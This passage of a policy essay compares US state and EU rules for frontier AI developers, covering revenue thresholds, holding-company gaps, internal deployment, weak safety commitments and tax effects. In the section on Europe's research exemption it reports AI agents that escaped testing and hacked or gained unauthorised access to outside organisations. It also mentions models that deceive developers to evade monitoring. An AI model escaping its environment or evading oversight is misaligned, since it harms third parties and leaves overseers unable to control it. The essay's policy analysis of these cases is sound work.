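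Revenue could become a misleading test sooner, because a new laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. New York's original law would have covered such a company. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it applied to developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. Amendments in March 2026 replaced this with California's revenue test. A laboratory with little revenue must still report serious incidents and publish basic facts about models it releases, but it doesn't have to write a framework or submit summaries of internal risks.

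The laws also depend on developers being private. New York and Illinois apply theirs only to nongovernmental bodies. California's does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and all three exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If the President nationalised a laboratory, as in one variation on *AI 2027*, state regulators would lose most of their authority over it.

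### Does the holding-company gap exist again?

The AI laws close part of the gap that let holding companies escape the state electricity commissions. They count affiliates' revenue towards the $500 million threshold, so a rich parent can't avoid them by putting its AI research in a small subsidiary. Google DeepMind, for example, would be a large developer even if it earned nothing, because its parent Alphabet earns far more than the threshold.

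But affiliates count only towards revenue. The duties fall on whoever trained the model or initiated the training, so a parent may have none, even if it sets the safety budget and decides when to release the model. A court might find that the parent had initiated the training, but this would be much harder to argue if the parent bought the developer afterwards. Illinois gives auditors access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, but doesn't make clear whether this includes a parent's records. Electricity commissions had similar trouble when they tried to learn what a holding company's services really cost.

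Joint ventures could leave a wider gap. Suppose three companies, each with revenue of $10 billion, own equal shares of a laboratory that has revenue of $100 million. If none of them controls it, none is an affiliate, and the laboratory falls $400 million short of the revenue test even though its owners' combined revenue is $30 billion. A regulator could argue that the three owners control it together, but the definition doesn't settle whether they do.

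New York and Illinois also require large developers to disclose their owners. A privately held developer must list everyone with an interest of 5% or more, while a publicly traded one lists only those with 50% or more. New York requires a new statement every two years, and Illinois every year. Both also require one when the model changes owners or the information changes materially.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows how much such a list could miss. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) describes the arrangement in the company's October filing. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through their own company. That company is a holding company in the old sense, because it has far more control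 than the money invested in its one share would normally give it.

It is unclear whether one share with most of the votes counts as a 50% interest. If "interest" means a share of the company's value, the founders' company would not appear on the list. The founders also lose their control once fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. Since ownership of the model itself would not change, Anthropic might not have to file a new statement when that happened. Federal securities rules would probably provide much of the missing information, because listed companies must disclose who holds large blocks of votes. State regulators would then know who was in control, but would still have no duties to impose on them.

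This gap is less serious than the one Samuel Insull and his rivals used. Their inflated fees defeated the purpose of regulating prices, whereas an AI developer is still liable for breaking its own framework if its parent cuts its safety budget. But the penalty is small. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, and the other two states at most $3 million for a repeat offence. A parent that expects to gain $100 million by releasing a model early might well accept such a fine.

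### Models that companies keep to themselves

AI companies often use a model internally before selling it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

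The three states anticipated that developers would use their own AI models internally. Large developers must assess the risks of this use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and normally send the state a summary every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York requires the regulator to agree to it.

The public's knowledge depends much more on releases. A developer must publish a transparency report when it *deploys* a model, which means making it available to a third party, so a model kept inside the company never triggers this duty. The summaries of internal risks are exempt from public records laws. If the strongest models stayed internal, officials would still hear about them, but voters, journalists and outside researchers would know much less. Illinois's audits would help a little, because developers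 must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

The laws also differ in how they treat openly released weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model.

| | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates | Count towards revenue but have no duties of their own | No revenue test; duties fall on whoever puts the model on the market under its own name |
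| Internal use | Covered, mostly through confidential reports | Disputed |
| Openly released weights | Release counts as deployment; people who later alter the model are mostly not covered | Lighter duties for some open-source models |

Under the state laws, a company that publishes its model's weights must issue the same report as one that sells access. Somebody who downloads the model and removes its safeguards probably doesn't count as a frontier developer, because removing them takes far fewer calculations than the threshold of 10^26. The original developer has to report serious incidents, but it can't monitor copies running on other people's computers. The European Commission exempts some openly licensed models from certain duties if their developers are sufficiently transparent, but the Act denies this exemption to models that pose systemic risk. In both places, most duties that apply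 after release suit a company that runs the model on its own servers and can correct or withdraw it.

### The dispute over Europe's research exemption

The EU rules depend more heavily on companies selling their models. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report that the Commission's AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, says the office thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that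 formal investigations could begin in December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The agents were taking part in tests, so the companies have an obvious defence. The Commission could reply that the same article does not protect testing in real-world conditions, and that hacking another firm meets that description. But that exclusion seems to concern tests that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, rather than tests from which an agent escapes.

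The Act requires developers of models it already covers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A company that eventually sells a model may therefore be legally responsible for what happened during its development. If the company never sells the model, that duty might never arise, which would give a company with a dangerous model a legal reason to keep it internal.

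Pistillo, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes to reconcile the provisions by reading the Act as covering ordinary use inside the company but not experiments before any use. Article 2(6) still exempts a model that the company develops and uses solely for scientific research. On this reading, the Act would cover a model that writes a company's code and handles its legal work. The exemption would apply more plausibly to a model that only designs its successor, although *AI 2027* treats that use as the most dangerous.

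Another difficulty is that the Act treats AI systems differently from the models inside them. It covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the Union, but its rules for general-purpose models mention only placing them on the market. Apollo Research thinks this difference matters little in practice, because companies build their internal models into systems, and those models should then count as being on the market. However, the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

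Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. This would cover a model that screens a bank's loan applications, but it is less clear whether it covers one that does research in California for a product that may never exist.

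The weakness comes partly from the Act's origins in product-safety law. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites critics who object that such law concentrates duties on the moment when a product enters the market. Unlike a kettle, an AI agent with an internet connection can harm the public before anyone buys it.

California's SB 53 names internal use, but it might not have required a report of the summer's incidents either. The law defines a critical safety incident mainly by deaths, injuries or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts if this greatly increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer would probably not qualify.

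### Who can change a company's promises?

The leading AI companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for AI that could speed up or automate AI research, and have committed to testing whether their models reach them. These promises depend on managers who are willing and able to keep them, even if a rival makes no such promise.

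In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). It had first published its safety policy in September 2023, so a plan for 2030 that relied on those commitments would have lost them in under three years. The company, its founders and its legal form had all stayed the same, which shows that a firm's promise can be much less durable than the firm.

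SB 53 would not have prevented such a change, even to a promise in a framework that the law covers. A large developer may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore makes a promise enforceable only until the company withdraws it. It also creates a perverse incentive to promise little, because a company that does so has less to break. Publication still has some value, since customers, staff and legislators can see when a company weakens or withdraws a promise and ask why.

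Ownership structures are harder to change than policies. Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to hold its stock directly, which should make them less inclined to put the share price first, and their power to elect most of the board does not expire. But the company can amend the arrangement, and the trust's independence matters only if directors are willing to overrule managers. The founders, who control most of the other votes, might support the trust for many years. A plan that relies on their support should state how many founders have to stay.

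### Inspections on the nuclear model

Many proposals for an international agreement copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Because few companies can make advanced chips, several of the proposals Hatz reviews would control them the way nuclear agreements control uranium. Under one proposal, "Chips for Peace", members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict the supply of chips to countries that don't join.

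The plan depends on states that can inspect data centres and on a small number of chip suppliers. States are probably the more durable of the two. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model halves each year, as in the earlier example, then after three years inspectors would have to find projects an eighth as large. More chip makers, or training runs spread across many small sites, would make their job harder still. Unlike uranium, chips also have millions of harmless buyers.

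A treaty would also need the right political conditions. Hatz describes the argument that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop weapons spreading. The United States and China may not see AI this way until each believes that the other's AI, or its own, could destroy it. Critics add that a club of chip-producing countries would widen the gap between rich and poor states. Excluded countries would then have a reason to build their own chip industries, which would gradually weaken the club's control.

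Hatz's review also discusses "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a plan that needs no treaty. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain a decisive lead. The plan depends even more on today's industry. A threat to disable a giant data centre is credible because everyone knows where it is, but there would be no obvious target if the same work could run in a thousand ordinary buildings.

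### Taxing wages or sharing profits

Governments in rich countries raise much of their money from wages, through income tax and social insurance. If AI reduces the share of income that goes to workers, a government could lose revenue just as more people need help. How much it loses depends on what happens to profits. For example, a hypothetical government that takes 30% of wages and 20% of profits would lose $10 for every $100 of income that shifted from wages to profits.

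| | Today | Wages halve | Wages halve, economy grows by half | The same, but half the profits go abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 70 | 120 | 120 |
| Tax on wages | 18 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tax on profits | 8 | 14 | 24 | 12 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 23 | 33 | 21 |

Halving wages costs the government only 3 of its 26 units of revenue, because it collects more from profits, and with enough growth its revenue rises. It loses more if profits go abroad. A country that hosts the leading AI companies could therefore replace its wage taxes fairly easily, but one that only buys their services might struggle. Plans for a national dividend from AI often overlook the countries that only buy these services.

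Welfare systems have a related weakness. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) argues that labour institutions revolve around jobs and firms, while robots that run on general AI models take over tasks within jobs. In a warehouse, for example, robots might do all the carrying while the same people go on packing and checking. Unemployment does not rise, so benefits triggered by job loss pay nothing, even if hours and wages fall. Liu recommends standard reports on where firms use these robots, and funds that pay out automatically when agreed measures of harm cross a threshold. Liu admits that data on the robots are still thin, so the argument rests on how they might spread rather than on measured effects.

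Sharing profits directly would avoid the need for wages, but somebody still has to own the profits and be willing or obliged to share them. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits that become enormous relative to the world economy. This would work best if one company earned those profits. If the gains went to thousands of firms using cheap AI, perhaps none would earn enough to trigger the clause. The pledge by each of Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their equity depends even more on particular people. According to Fortune, they can give it away without losing voting control.

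### The case for simple rules

A law aimed at today's largest developers can still be good. These companies have the most capable models now, and legislators can identify them without predicting the industry of 2035. Computing power and revenue are also easy to measure. A developer can estimate its computing needs before training begins, but it may not know how dangerous a model is until afterwards. The California Legislature requires anyone recommending new definitions to consider whether they are simple, predictable and verifiable by outsiders.

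Shared definitions also mean companies don't have to meet a different test in every state. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act close to California's law.

Legislators can also correct a simple rule once it stops working, and if they can do so quickly, they do not need to foresee every corporate structure. New York rewrote its definitions about three months after the governor signed the original act, before the act took effect. Illinois took less than three weeks. The bill's sponsor filed its first amendment on 11 May 2026, and both houses had passed the amended bill by 29 May, with no votes against it in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

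But Illinois was largely copying a law that California had already passed, and few legislators objected. Closing a gap is harder when powerful companies profit from it, as Congress found when utilities fought the 1935 holding company bill. A simple rule is safest if legislators write it to last only a few years, collect information that would show when it is failing, and avoid promises they can't take back. Chicago made such a promise in the 1890s when it granted an electricity company a fifty-year franchise.

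### Rules that can change with the industry

Each of the state laws provides for some kind of review. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". New York's regulator may recommend updates from 2028, and Illinois's from 2029. None of these agencies can change the definitions on its own. The bill versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier draft would have let California's Attorney General update one definition, but legislators removed that power.

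New York's regulator can make rules to carry out the state's act and may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could perhaps require developers to report changes of control that the ownership list would miss. The European Commission can go further. It can change the amount of computing power, currently 10^25 calculations, at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. It can also designate a model below that level if other evidence suggests that the model is dangerous.

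Officials can use such powers to weaken a law as easily as to strengthen it. An official who can lower a threshold can usually raise it, and companies have more reason than anyone else to lobby for a higher one. Lyon and Wilson's evidence that state commissions came to favour utilities is a reason not to give a regulator wide discretion without outside scrutiny. One safeguard would be to let officials extend a law quickly but require a legislative vote to narrow it.

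Legislators could also apply the law to any developer that meets at least one of several criteria. A laboratory with no revenue would then qualify through its spending on computing, as it would have under the first version of New York's law, and a small team with an unusually dangerous model would qualify through the results of safety tests. This would also cover more companies that are harmless, so the duties for those that meet only one criterion might need to be lighter.

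The holding-company problem needs a different remedy, one that attaches duties to control of the model. Anyone who could decide how a frontier model is trained, used or copied would have to register, whether they trained it, bought it or owned the company that did. Congress similarly required the holding companies themselves to register with the SEC in 1935. For joint ventures, the law could add the revenue of every owner with, say, at least a 10% share to the venture's own. The laboratory with three owners in the earlier example would then count as having $30.1 billion in revenue instead of $100 million.

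Finally, a law can prepare for its own replacement. All three states let a developer meet their incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that a state agency has approved. If Congress acts, the states can hand over this part of the work without repealing their laws. The electricity commissions had no such arrangement, and after the Supreme Court's 1927 ruling on wholesale power, it took eight years for a federal body to take over what they could no longer regulate. With an expiry date, legislators would have to look at the industry again before renewing the law, even if Congress did nothing. But they might fail to agree and let a useful law lapse, so it would be safer for the old duties to continue until a new vote replaced them.
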